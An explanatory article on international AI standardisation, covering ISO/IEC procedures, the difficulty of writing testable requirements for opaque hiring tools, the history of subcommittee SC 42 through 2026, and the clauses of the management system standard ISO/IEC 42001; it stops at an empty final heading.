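# International standards for AI: the ISO/IEC committee and the difficulty of specifying opaque systems

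## What a technical standard is, and why AI is hard to write one for

A technical standard is a published document that specifies how to make, test, describe or manage something, so that strangers can rely on the same result. Standards specify the size of a shipping container, the way to write a date and the thickness of the pins on an electrical plug. Two organisations in Geneva publish many of the most widely used standards: ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which covers most fields, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical and electronic technology. Both are non-governmental, and neither can compel anyone to follow its standards. Each member is the one standards body that represents its country and casts its vote, such as ANSI for the United States.

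Computing falls within the remits of both ISO and IEC, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. In October 2017, JTC 1 voted unanimously to create SC 42, the subcommittee for artificial intelligence (IEC, 2017). JTC 1 long had its own procedures, most recently those in the *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023). Since 5 October 2026, a single rulebook has covered ISO, IEC and JTC 1.

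### From proposal to publication

That rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), sets out the procedure. Suppose that a national body wants an international standard for software that ranks job applicants. It justifies the project on a form, nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. The committee's participating members, or P-members, then vote by correspondence for twelve weeks, which the chair can cut to eight. Observing members receive the papers and may comment. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. A vote against the proposal counts only if it comes with a written reason.

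The experts meet in a working group and revise a working draft until they agree on it. The committee then circulates a committee draft to the national bodies, which have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may circulate several drafts before the chair decides that the P-members have reached consensus.

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues", and add that it need not mean unanimity. The committee's leadership alone judges whether an objection is sustained and whether the objectors are an important enough part of the interests at stake. It must then try in good faith to resolve the objection, but if it fails, it can record the opposition and carry on. The objectors can appeal. National bodies largely decide who gets to object. Each should take account of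 all interests in its country, but software firms can afford experts' time and travel more easily than job seekers can.

The text now goes to all national bodies as an enquiry draft, for a twelve-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions are not counted, and neither are votes against that come without technical comments. The quarter rule can be the stricter of the two. If only 30 P-members vote, 20 in favour and 10 against, the draft meets the two-thirds rule but fails because a third of the votes are against. It would need 23 in favour. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the share against falls to a quarter and the draft passes. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore get a text approved even when a third of the voting P-members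 oppose it.

A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it, and the national bodies have six weeks to vote again under the same thresholds. Nobody may change this final draft except to fix errors. Publication follows within six weeks.

Until October 2026, projects ran on development tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. In May 2026, ISO (2026) notified its committees that a single limit would replace these tracks. Each project has 36 months to reach the final-draft stage. A full international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, compared with nine under the old rules. The central office automatically cancels any project that misses its deadline. ISO (2026) still used the old track labels, mostly the 36-month one, in a July 2026 list of proposals. Hamaoka (2026), in *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a briefing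 for the Japanese Standards Association, explained that projects already under way with an extension would move automatically to 36 months plus 12.

The 36 months exclude the earlier vote on the proposal and the final steps of circulating the last draft, voting on it and publishing it, which can take another 24 weeks. A project that uses all its time therefore takes about three years and eight months, or four years and eight months with the extension. The committee may also have spent up to two years on a preliminary study. Developers of language models replace their leading products several times in that time.

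### Requirements, recommendations and lighter documents

In a technical standard, a clause with "shall" is a requirement, which anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet. A clause with "should" is a recommendation, which a firm can ignore and still make that claim. When drafters cannot agree on a "shall", they can change it to "should". A reader who wants to know what a standard obliges anyone to do can start by searching for "shall".

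Committees can also choose a lighter type of document than an international standard. A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a draft standard that ran out of time or lost its vote. Competing specifications on the same subject are allowed, provided that none conflicts with an international standard. A publicly available specification meets an urgent market need and can begin as another organisation's text. Technical reports are purely informative.

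| Document | May contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes against | First review within five years |
| Technical specification | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting | First review within five years |
| Publicly available specification | Yes | Simple majority of P-members voting | At most six years, then conversion or withdrawal |
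| Technical report | No, nor recommendations | Simple majority of P-members voting | First review within five years |

All four carry an ISO/IEC number and look similar on a vendor's website, but nobody can check a firm's claim that it "follows" a technical report.

### Checking, and the sources of force

Conformity assessment means checking that something meets a standard's requirements. The maker can check and publish a declaration, the buyer can check before paying, or an outside body can check and issue a certificate. ISO and IEC do not issue certificates, and in many countries an accreditation body examines the bodies that do. A certificate is more credible than the maker's own word, though the firm being examined normally pays the certifier. It is also evidence only that the standard's requirements were met. If the standard requires a written complaints procedure, the auditor looks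 for the procedure and some sign that staff use it, so the certificate is not evidence that any complaint succeeded.

Following a standard is voluntary, and most of the pressure to do so comes from contracts, procurement rules and laws. A buyer can require the standard in a contract, which makes ignoring it a breach. A public authority can refuse bids from firms without a certificate. Legislators can cite a standard in a statute or reward those who follow it. Under the European Union's presumption of conformity, for example, anyone who follows certain European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover, unless someone shows otherwise.

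The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also requires member states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that writes its own rules for hiring software may therefore have to explain to its trading partners why it did not use an existing ISO/IEC standard. The WTO committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles, including openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus, for deciding which standards count as international. ISO and IEC say their procedures safeguard these principles, so the long rounds of comment and voting serve partly to maintain the legal status of their standards.

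A parliament can write a standard into law, but ISO's guidance for drafters rules out clauses in a standard that require compliance with the law. It permits only informative references to the law. A standard for hiring software therefore cannot simply require a firm to obey discrimination law. The committee has to specify in its own terms what the firm or the software must do.

### Four parts of a testable requirement

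A requirement that a laboratory can check has four parts: a defined object, a measurable property, a threshold and a repeatable test. A clause for a household plug might read, "When the plug carries 16 amperes for one hour, its terminals shall not become more than 45 degrees warmer than the room." The object is a finished plug of a stated type, the property is the rise in temperature, and the threshold is 45 degrees. The test is to pass 16 amperes through the plug for one hour and measure the temperature at a specified point on the terminals. Different laboratories will get nearly the same figure. A few samples can represent a million plugs from the same production line because the plugs are alike, and a test at 16 amperes also covers lower currents because they produce less heat.

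The hiring software starts with a model developer, a firm that trains a large language model and sells access to it. Such a model is a program that has learned from vast quantities of text to produce text. A second firm, the vendor, builds a ranking tool that sends the model each application with the job description and the vendor's instructions, then turns the answer into a score. An employer buys the tool and receives three hundred applications for a post. The recruiter reads the thirty with the highest scores, and the applicant in 140th place gets a rejection by e-mail.

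It is unclear whether a clause would apply to the language model, to the vendor's tool, or to the tool with this employer's settings and job description. If the developer replaces the model in April and the vendor rewrites its instructions in May, a certificate from March describes a product that no longer exists. A committee can address this by applying the standard to a numbered version in a stated use and requiring a new test after every change. Retesting costs money, and the vendor can do it only if the developer announces its changes.

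The property is harder to specify. Suppose the committee wants the tool to treat two groups of applicants equally. It could require equal selection rates, meaning that the same share of each group gets through. Or it could require equal error rates, meaning that suitable applicants have the same chance of getting through in both groups, and so do unsuitable ones. Both requirements sound fair, but they can conflict. Suppose a tool passes 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in each group, so its error rates are equal. If half of group A is suitable, its selection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%. If 30% of group B is suitable, its rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. Whenever the share of suitable people differs between the groups, only a tool that does no better than chance can meet both requirements. The employer also never learns how rejected applicants would have done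 in the job, so some of the data needed to calculate the error rates is missing.

United States federal guidelines of 1978 set a threshold for selection rates, treating a rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as evidence of adverse impact. The tool just described has a ratio of 0.76 and would fail, despite its equal error rates. But the four-fifths figure is a policy choice. Engineers can justify a limit for the plug by the temperature at which its insulation starts to degrade, but they have no similar measurement for how much inequality should be allowed in a ranking. National bodies from countries with different discrimination laws would have to negotiate the number.

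Testing is difficult too, though statistics help. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different scores on different days. Small samples add more noise. A tool with true selection rates of 50% and 42.5% has a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. With 100 test applications from each group, it will fail about one time in three by chance. With 10,000 from each group, it will almost never fail. A standard that sets the threshold but not the sample size therefore does little to determine whether a tool passes.

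None of the four parts of a standard is wholly missing for AI. Money and discipline can mostly provide the object and the test, at least for a version of the tool that nobody changes. The property and the threshold depend on agreement about what the tool ought to do, which better instruments will not produce.

### Three sources of opacity

Engineers know why metal heats up, so they can predict how a plug will behave at currents they haven't tested. A tester who has run 10,000 applications through the hiring tool has no comparable basis for predicting how it will rank the next one, which may come from an applicant with an unusual career or a foreign degree. The tool is an opaque system, meaning that either nobody can work out the reasons for its output from its design, code or parameters, or somebody keeps them secret.

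*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), a study of classification systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical expertise, and opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. A standard has to deal with each of these obstacles differently.

All three are present in the hiring case. The vendor keeps its instructions to the model secret, because competitors could copy them and applicants could tailor their letters to them. A clause can deal with this secrecy by requiring the vendor to open its files to an assessor who must keep them confidential. The recruiter could not understand the files anyway. For that problem, a clause can require a plain-language summary, or an expert can read the files on the recruiter's behalf.

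Both remedies are hard to apply to the learned model because of its scale and complexity. A large language model computes its output from billions of parameters, numbers that the training process adjusted step by step, and no single parameter represents "relevant experience" or "gap in employment". Even with full access to the model, the developer's own engineers cannot look up why the applicant came 140th, though researchers have methods that recover part of the answer. Publishing every parameter would end the secrecy without explaining the ranking to the applicant.

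The sources of opacity are easy to confuse, and firms may have reason to confuse them. A vendor that declines to explain a ranking can claim that nobody understands neural networks, even when its own plain-English instructions to the model would explain much of the result. Drafters who treat opacity as a single technical problem risk excusing opacity that a disclosure clause could have removed.

### Accountability, transparency and recourse

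A committee that cannot write a testable clause about the ranking can still write one about the firms. "The vendor shall keep a record of every change to the tool" requires something specific, and an auditor can check it in an afternoon. Whether such a clause helps the applicant is a separate question from whether it can be checked, and three terms help to distinguish the two.

Transparency means making suitable information about a system available to those who need it, and what is suitable depends on the reader. The employer needs to know which jobs and groups of applicants the vendor tested the tool on. The applicant needs to know, to begin with, that software did the ranking. Neither has much use for the model's parameters.

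Accountability means that a named party must answer for a system's effects and that others can make it do so. With three firms in the chain, each can blame another. The employer bought a product in good faith, the vendor built on a model it cannot inspect, and the developer offered a general-purpose service and never saw the job advertisement. A standard can require each firm to name a responsible person, but only a contract, a regulator or a court can compel an answer.

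Recourse is an affected person's ability to learn of an output, contest it, have it corrected, or obtain compensation. An applicant cannot contest a ranking without knowing it exists, and nobody can correct the ranking if the vendor kept no record of which version of the tool produced it.

A firm can supply any of these without the others. The vendor may publish excellent documentation while no one accepts responsibility for a bad ranking. The employer may take full responsibility and pay compensation without being able to explain what went wrong. An appeal may go to a recruiter who sees the same score and confirms it. The applicant also has no part in most of the arrangements that give a standard its force, because they are not a party to the contract between employer and vendor or a customer of the certifier. If an auditor finds that the vendor broke a requirement, the vendor may lose its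 certificate, but the applicant will probably never hear about it.

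## The ISO/IEC committee on AI, 2017 to 2026

JTC 1 created SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok on 6 October 2017. JTC 1 had already published a vocabulary of basic AI terms in 1995 and later added machine learning and neural networks. It gave its reasons for now wanting a whole subcommittee in the founding papers, which IEC circulated for ratification. More data and computing power had brought more AI products to market, more organisations wanted to write standards for them, and governments were taking an interest, so regulation might follow. JTC 1 expected standards to help people communicate about AI and to address "the interests and concerns of governments and society". It also thought AI would need standards to gain widespread acceptance, so promoting the technology was one of SC 42's purposes from the start.

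SC 42 runs JTC 1's programme of AI standards and advises the other ISO and IEC committees whose subjects involve AI, such as medical equipment or machinery. Those committees still write their own standards.

The United States took the secretariat, through ANSI, and supplied the chair, Wael William Diab. According to ISO, his term now runs to the end of 2027, for a total of ten years. The chair has some power, because he decides when the participating members have reached consensus. China expressed an interest in a vice-chair position and offered to host the first meeting, which took place in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. The committee history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists no past or present vice-chair.

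### The dispute over societal concerns

JTC 1 had recommended that SC 42 work on foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. After ISO's Technical Management Board, which helps to ratify new subcommittees, reviewed the plan, it no longer included societal concerns. At the Beijing meeting SC 42 asked to restore the subject. It conceded that the term was very broad and covered matters inside and outside JTC 1's remit, and sent a paper explaining what it meant by the term. JTC 1 backed the request, and the ISO and IEC boards then completed the ratification.

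Diab said in *The new frontier for artificial intelligence*, an ISO article from the committee's early days, that SC 42's remit covered algorithmic bias, eavesdropping and the safety of industrial AI, but not AI's effect on the labour force. In the hiring example, SC 42 may deal with a tool that treats two groups of applicants unequally, but not with the recruiters who lose their jobs to it.

SC 42 moved slowly after winning the argument. In October 2018 it assigned societal concerns "for now" to its groups on trustworthiness and use cases. In April 2019 it approved a separate technical report on ethical and societal concerns, TR 24368, but technical reports cannot contain requirements. Four years later it agreed to hold a vote on a proposal for practical guidance. In October 2024 it agreed, over the objections of Germany and the United Kingdom, to hold a vote on a proposed template for documenting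 the ethical implications of an AI application.

### Working groups and goals

SC 42 started with one working group and three study groups. By April 2019 it had the five working groups that still do most of the drafting:

- WG 1, foundational standards, which covers terminology and also management systems
- WG 2, data, which began as a group on big data that SC 42 took over from JTC 1
- WG 3, trustworthiness
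- WG 4, use cases and applications
- WG 5, computational approaches

WG 3 does most of the work on opaque systems, including work on transparency, explainability, human oversight and bias. SC 42 also has joint groups with other committees on subjects such as software testing, health informatics and functional safety. In October 2024 it approved another with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, to write guidance on schemes for assessing AI systems themselves.

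*Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (Diab, 2024) sets out the goals of the committee, SC 42. The committee collects demands from businesses, regulators and the public and tries to turn them into technical requirements. Its standards should be "horizontal", meaning they apply across industries, and committees for particular industries can add detail. It also wants to make certification and outside audits possible. To check that its drafts are broad enough, SC 42 gathers descriptions of how people use AI. It published more than 130 in 2021 and had over 185 for the next edition by early 2024.

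SC 42's broad scope makes testable clauses harder to write. A clause that must suit a hiring tool, a factory robot and a medical scanner can hardly set one error limit that makes sense for all three. It can require each firm to choose and record a limit, which an auditor can check, but job applicants then depend on the firm's choice. The committee on human resource management, which exchanges documents with SC 42, would be better placed to set a limit for hiring.

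### Agreeing on words

A committee cannot write requirements for AI systems until its members agree on what counts as one. Suppose an employer ranks applicants with a spreadsheet that awards points for degrees and years of experience. A narrow definition of AI would exempt the spreadsheet, but one wide enough to include it would also cover a great deal of ordinary software. SC 42 gave this problem to WG 1, which was drafting the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989. When WG 1 met in Dublin in April 2019, it replaced the five definitions of artificial intelligence it had accumulated with a new one.

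The definition of AI changed between documents. The technical report TR 24028, published in May 2020, defines AI as the "capability of an engineered system to acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills". The final text of 22989 defines artificial intelligence as a field of research and development. It defines the thing that other standards can regulate, an "AI system", as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set.

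The later definition suits opaque systems better, because an assessor can see that the hiring tool produces a ranking but would struggle to tell whether it applies knowledge. But the employer's spreadsheet also produces a recommendation, so the definition does little to separate AI from other software.

Diab said in ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022) that thirty-five countries voted on the enquiry draft, and that academics, regulators, ethicists and people with legal backgrounds took part alongside the engineers. The catalogue entry from ISO/IEC (2022) lists a due date of 7 March 2022 and a publication date of 19 July. SC 42 later supported making the standard free to download, and it now is. Most ISO standards are not free. The 43-page TR 24028, for example, costs 196 Swiss francs in the catalogue of ISO/IEC (2020).

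In November 2022, four months after 22989 appeared, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, soon became the best-known kind of AI, but the new vocabulary did not cover it adequately. SC 42 began amendments to 22989 and to its companion, a framework for machine-learning systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) moved both amendments to a 36-month timetable, with a committee draft due in October 2025 and publication on 26 October 2026. No country objected to the change. Even if SC 42 kept to that timetable, it would publish its terms for generative AI almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

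### Opaque systems in the first trustworthiness report

SC 42 approved TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI, in October 2018. The published report (ISO/IEC, 2020) has a clause on "opaqueness" that fills less than a page. It appears in a chapter on vulnerabilities, threats and challenges, between clauses on unpredictability and on the difficulty of specifying AI systems. The report covers remedies at greater length, with about three pages on explainability alone and further clauses on transparency and on points at which a person can intervene.

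The report distinguishes between ex-ante explanation, given before the event, and ex-post explanation, given after it. A vendor that publishes a general account of how its hiring tool scores applications gives an ex-ante explanation. An applicant ranked 140th wants an ex-post explanation of that ranking, and the vendor's general account may not help. The report also has a clause on how to evaluate explanations.

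The drafters explicitly left out the specification of levels of trustworthiness, so the report sets no thresholds and remains a survey.

Its definitions matter more, since they show how SC 42 understood the central terms at the time. Trustworthiness is the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders include anyone a decision affects, so the applicant is one. But the applicant expects a fair hearing while the employer expects a quick shortlist, and the definition gives no way to choose between these expectations.

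The drafters took a definition of accountability from JTC 1's general computing vocabulary. Under that definition, a system has accountability if people can trace an entity's actions to that entity and no other. A log that links each ranking to a particular version of the vendor's tool would meet it, even if neither the vendor nor the employer ever had to answer for a bad ranking.

The report recommends transparency and explainability, but the list of terms defines neither. SC 42 addressed them in later projects, ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254, which took far longer.

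### How long the documents took

TR 24028 took 19 months. The table compares it with seven later or longer projects. The count usually starts at the plenary meeting where SC 42 approved a project or agreed to put it to a vote. For 22989 it starts in October 2017, when JTC 1 was already voting on the first two AI proposals, and for 38507 it starts at the meeting that set the first timetable.

The last column names AI systems that were new or prominent at the two dates. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go. Google's BERT analysed text, OpenAI's GPT models generated text, and DALL-E 2 made pictures from written descriptions.

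| Document | Start | Published | Time taken | AI at the start and at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028, trustworthiness | October 2018 | May 2020 | 1 year 7 months | BERT; GPT-3 |
| 22989, terminology | October 2017 | July 2022 | 4 years 9 months | AlphaGo Zero; DALL-E 2 |
| 38507, governance | April 2019 | April 2022 | 3 years | GPT-2; DALL-E 2 |
| 42001, management system | October 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 2 months | GPT-3; GPT-4 |
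| 42005, impact assessment | April 2022 | 2025 | About 3 years | DALL-E 2; coding agents |
| 12792, transparency | October 2021 | 2025 | About 4 years | GPT-3; coding agents |
| TS 6254, explainability | October 2020 | 2025 | Over 4 years | GPT-3; coding agents |
| 42105, human oversight | April 2023 | Still in development in October 2024 | At least 18 months | GPT-4; none |

AI had changed by the time even the quickest document was published. ISO/IEC (2020) published TR 24028 on 28 May 2020, the same day OpenAI's researchers posted their paper on GPT-3. Work on TS 6254 began a few months later and finished when AI agents were writing and running software. An explanation technique that worked on a small classifier in 2020 might be of little use for such an agent, but a duty to name a responsible manager is less affected by changes in the technology.

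Formal procedure accounts for only part of these times. Under the present rules, the periods for voting, comment and publication add up to 44 weeks if the committee repeats none of them. ISO/IEC 22989 took about 248 weeks. The committee spent the rest drafting, answering comments and waiting for meetings.

Some of the other delays were also procedural. SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management system standard in October 2019, approved the required justification study in April 2020 and the project plan in October 2020. Drafting of 42001 therefore did not properly begin until a year after the group was set up. The first timetable for 38507 already allowed 31 months, and the document came out about five months late.

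Diab told ANSI in 2022 that SC 42 was adding about ten projects a year and had "to do more with the same resources". That year the committee created a group to recommend how to handle comments on drafts. In 2024 it extended the trial of the group's recommendations by a year and gave national bodies at least four weeks to respond to any issue that a comment meeting had not reached.

Disagreement is harder to measure, because SC 42 records a new deadline and any objections to it, but seldom the reason for the change. The clearest case is 22989, for which the experts still had five definitions of AI 18 months after the proposal went to a vote. There was also a dispute over responsibility for 38507. SC 40, JTC 1's subcommittee on IT governance, had an interest in the project, but SC 42 supported it only if SC 42 led it. The two subcommittees settled on a joint group administered by SC 42.

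Committee members probably disagreed over TS 6254, though the evidence is indirect. It was still at the committee-draft stage in April 2024, three and a half years after SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a vote. Since a technical specification needs only one vote for publication, the formal steps cannot explain the delay. In the meantime, "methods" for explainability became "approaches" in the title, and "interpretability" was added. This suggests that members argued about what they could promise in the document, but a shortage of experts' time could also have caused the delay.

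SC 42 postponed many deadlines with little resistance. In April 2024 it set July 2025 as the publication date for a specification on verifying AI systems. At its October meeting it moved the date to July 2026, and nobody objected. The United Kingdom objected to two other postponements at that meeting, and Japan to one.

### Members, companies and outside organisations

SC 42 began with just under a dozen participating countries. By December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members, and by February 2024 Diab counted 39 and 25. Participation also spread to new regions. For example, an expert from Uganda became the editor of a report on how people and machines work together.

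Output grew faster. In December 2020 SC 42 had six published documents and 22 in development. Some of the six dealt with big data and came from the programme it had inherited. Diab reported 25 published documents in February 2024, and by mid-2026 ISO credited SC 42 with 58 standards. The last figure comes from ISO's tally of contributions to the United Nations' development goals, so it may not match the earlier counts exactly. ISO's totals also mix documents that contain requirements with documents that do not, so the number of clauses an auditor could use will have grown less than tenfold.

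Companies cannot join or vote, but their employees can attend as experts from a national body. Diab was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei in the committee's early days, while he chaired it for the United States. He had previously worked for Cisco and Broadcom. SC 42's resolutions identify project editors by country, not employer, so national influence is far easier to trace than corporate influence.

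Outside organisations can read and argue about drafts as liaisons, but only national bodies vote. SC 42 had eight organisations in its main liaison category in December 2020 and 25 by mid-2026. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include both companies and civil society groups. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law is in another category, which limits it to working-group participation. Industry groups, standards bodies and international institutions hold far more of the places. The applicant's best chance of being heard is probably through a trade union or consumer group that persuades a national body to take up the point.

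### The 2026 plenaries

SC 42's members meet in plenary twice a year to approve projects, change deadlines and appoint editors. The 17th plenary, which had earlier been scheduled for Italy, took place in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026 and was the first in Southeast Asia. The hosts expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, from countries including the United States, China, Japan and Germany, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

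Singapore used the occasion to promote its proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. Galvez (2026) reported in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* that its officials argued for setting standards earlier because the technology was changing so fast. They also called credible certification and inclusive participation key to adoption. During the week, ANSI helped to train standards staff from Southeast Asian countries, and ISO ran a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. More than 250 people attended a separate event, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange*, where Diab gave a keynote. A poorer country can join SC 42 without having anyone who can comment on a hundred-page draft, so the training may increase participation more than another membership would.

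The parent committee, JTC 1, held a plenary in São Paulo in the first half of the year. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reported that it had assigned a new project on resource-efficient software to the subcommittee on sustainability, which is to work closely with SC 42 and the software engineers. JTC 1 also set up a group to propose how to identify committees whose work cuts across many fields, a description that fits SC 42, and agreed to survey national bodies about emerging subjects. SC 42 scheduled its 18th plenary for October 2026 in Sydney.

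### China's 78 standards and the question of rivalry

Each country has one vote, so no national body can get a text through alone, but a country can still shape a text by proposing it, writing the first draft and supplying the editor. On 24 November 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that the country had led the development of 78 international standards on AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reported that 29 are foundational, covering subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

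The Chinese word for "led" is *qiantou* (牵头), which means taking the lead in a joint effort. According to 王 (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, the official Sun Wei used it both for developing the 29 and for "promoting" the development of the 49 through 15 Chinese technical bodies. Neither phrase implies that a standard has been finished. 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, described a smart-city project with experts from 16 countries that had just won approval to start, and a series on predictive maintenance whose first part had already been published. China is also translating 78 of its national standards into other languages, but these are separate from the 78 international standards.

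The 78 cannot be China's share of SC 42's published work, since ISO credited the whole committee with only 58 standards a few months earlier. The sector standards belong largely to other committees. China's role within SC 42 is solid but not dominant. When SC 42 reappointed project editors in October 2024, China and the United States each had two of the 27 posts, while Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom each had four. A Chinese expert convened one of the five working groups.

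A few editorships can still matter if they cover important documents. The deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that European bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a China-led standard on data quality, as an important technical reference for judging whether AI systems comply with the rules. The regulator also described a joint proposal with other countries on risks in generative AI, such as deepfakes, as the world's first international standards proposal on governing that technology. The claim to be first depends largely on the word "governing", because SC 42 had agreed in 2024 to put an Indian-edited proposal on the quality of generative AI's output to a vote, and Singapore had made its testing proposal in the spring.

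The votes give some idea of whether rivalry or cooperation prevails. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records 34 decisions from the committee's October meeting in Versailles. Of these, 21 were unanimous, nine drew objections and four drew only abstentions.

Western countries objected to projects with editors from several countries, although one contested decision looks like a clash between China and the West. In that case, SC 42 agreed to hold a vote on a standard for describing machine-learning models, with a Chinese editor, over the objections of the United States and the United Kingdom, while seven other countries abstained. The United States also objected to all three proposals with Indian editors, and Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom joined it in opposing one of them. The United Kingdom objected six times, more than any other country,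 while China recorded no objections. The British objected, among other things, to a proposal with a Korean editor and to postponements of projects with German and Canadian editors.

This pattern looks more like a dispute over the number and quality of new projects than a contest between blocs. However, it covers only one meeting, and the votes do not reflect bargaining in the working groups, where experts settle most of the text. A country can slow a rival's project there by submitting a long list of technical comments. Cooperation is at least possible on technical subjects. In April 2024, SC 42 agreed unanimously to hold a vote on a standard for measuring the performance of AI systems, with one Chinese and one American editor.

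## Accountability through management: ISO/IEC 42001

Since no single error limit suits every AI system, SC 42 also wrote a standard for the firms behind the systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs itself, not how its products perform. It requires firms to plan, test, keep records and put someone in charge. Its introduction gives opacity as one reason for the standard, since firms that use AI for decisions, "sometimes in a non-transparent and non-explainable way", may need to manage it differently from ordinary software. The standard does not require them to remove the opacity.

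ISO/IEC 42001 came out on 18 December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO, 2023). The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it word for word. The European standards body CEN did the same in March 2026, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries had until September to follow. European adoption does not make the standard sufficient for compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which European drafters wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286.

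### The clauses, step by step

ISO's management system standards share the same clause numbers, titles and core definitions, with the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can therefore add AI to its existing policies, audits and meetings.

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool wants a certificate. Clause 4 requires it to identify its role, the laws that apply, the boundaries of its management system and its interested parties. Interested parties include anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are, so the applicant in 140th place is one. But the vendor decides which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and make someone responsible for meeting the standard.

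Clause 6 contains most of the AI-specific requirements. The vendor sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It identifies risks, assesses their consequences for itself, individuals and society, estimates their likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. It must also carry out an impact assessment, which covers only the effects on people and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Finally, the vendor plans what to do about the risks, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts any remaining risk.

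The standard sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Suppose the tool again has a ratio of 0.76 between the selection rates of the two groups. A vendor whose own criterion is 0.8 has to narrow the gap or have a manager accept it, while a vendor whose criterion is 0.7 can record the same result as acceptable. Both can meet the standard, though an auditor could ask the second vendor how it took account of the American four-fifths rule, because firms must consider the law that applies to them.

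Clause 7 covers staff, training and documents, and clause 8 requires the vendor to carry out its plans. Under clause 9, the vendor monitors the results and conducts internal audits, choosing auditors who can be impartial. Top management reviews the whole system at planned intervals, looking at audit results, past failures and changes in what interested parties need. When the vendor finds it has broken a requirement, clause 10 requires it to correct the problem, deal with the consequences and look for the cause.

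### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for reducing or otherwise changing a risk. They fall into nine areas.

| Area | Controls | Example for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data and software behind the tool |
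| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document possible effects on applicants |
| System life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs while the tool is in use |
| Data | 5 | Record where the data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell employers about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Set objectives for responsible use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with the developer and employers |

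The opening of Annex A in ISO/IEC 42001 permits firms to leave out controls or design their own, even though every control contains the word "shall", which normally marks a binding requirement. Clause 6 does bind the firm. It must decide which controls it needs, check them against Annex A to make sure it has missed none, and justify each inclusion and exclusion in a statement of applicability. The firm may exclude a control because its own risk assessment did not find it necessary.

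In practice most of the controls apply to most organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and auditors use the statement of applicability as their main guide to what a firm has in place. A vendor that excluded half the controls would have to justify many exclusions.

Annex B adds nearly 25 pages of guidance on the controls, including much of what would help the applicant. It recommends, for example, that a firm decide how to evaluate whether people subject to a decision can adequately interpret the system's output. But the guidance uses "should" and "can", and a firm does not have to justify ignoring it.

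### What an auditor would accept

One requirement in clause 6 reads, "The organization shall define a process for assessing the potential consequences for individuals". An auditor would probably accept a written procedure and a completed, dated assessment of the hiring tool that names the assessors, with some sign that the result was included in the risk assessment. The assessment meets this requirement whether it predicts lower rankings for older applicants or no harm.

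A control in Annex A requires the firm to "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system". The evidence would be a test plan, the criteria for passing and a report on the current version, so the auditor would not need to run the tool.

Clause 9 adds that "Top management shall review the organization's AI management system, at planned intervals". The vendor can produce minutes, a list of decisions and proof that somebody followed them up. The auditor can then interview a director who attended.

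These checks can expose failings such as an untested new version or a responsible manager who left a year ago, and they work equally well for a tool that nobody can explain.

### Guidance for boards and assessors

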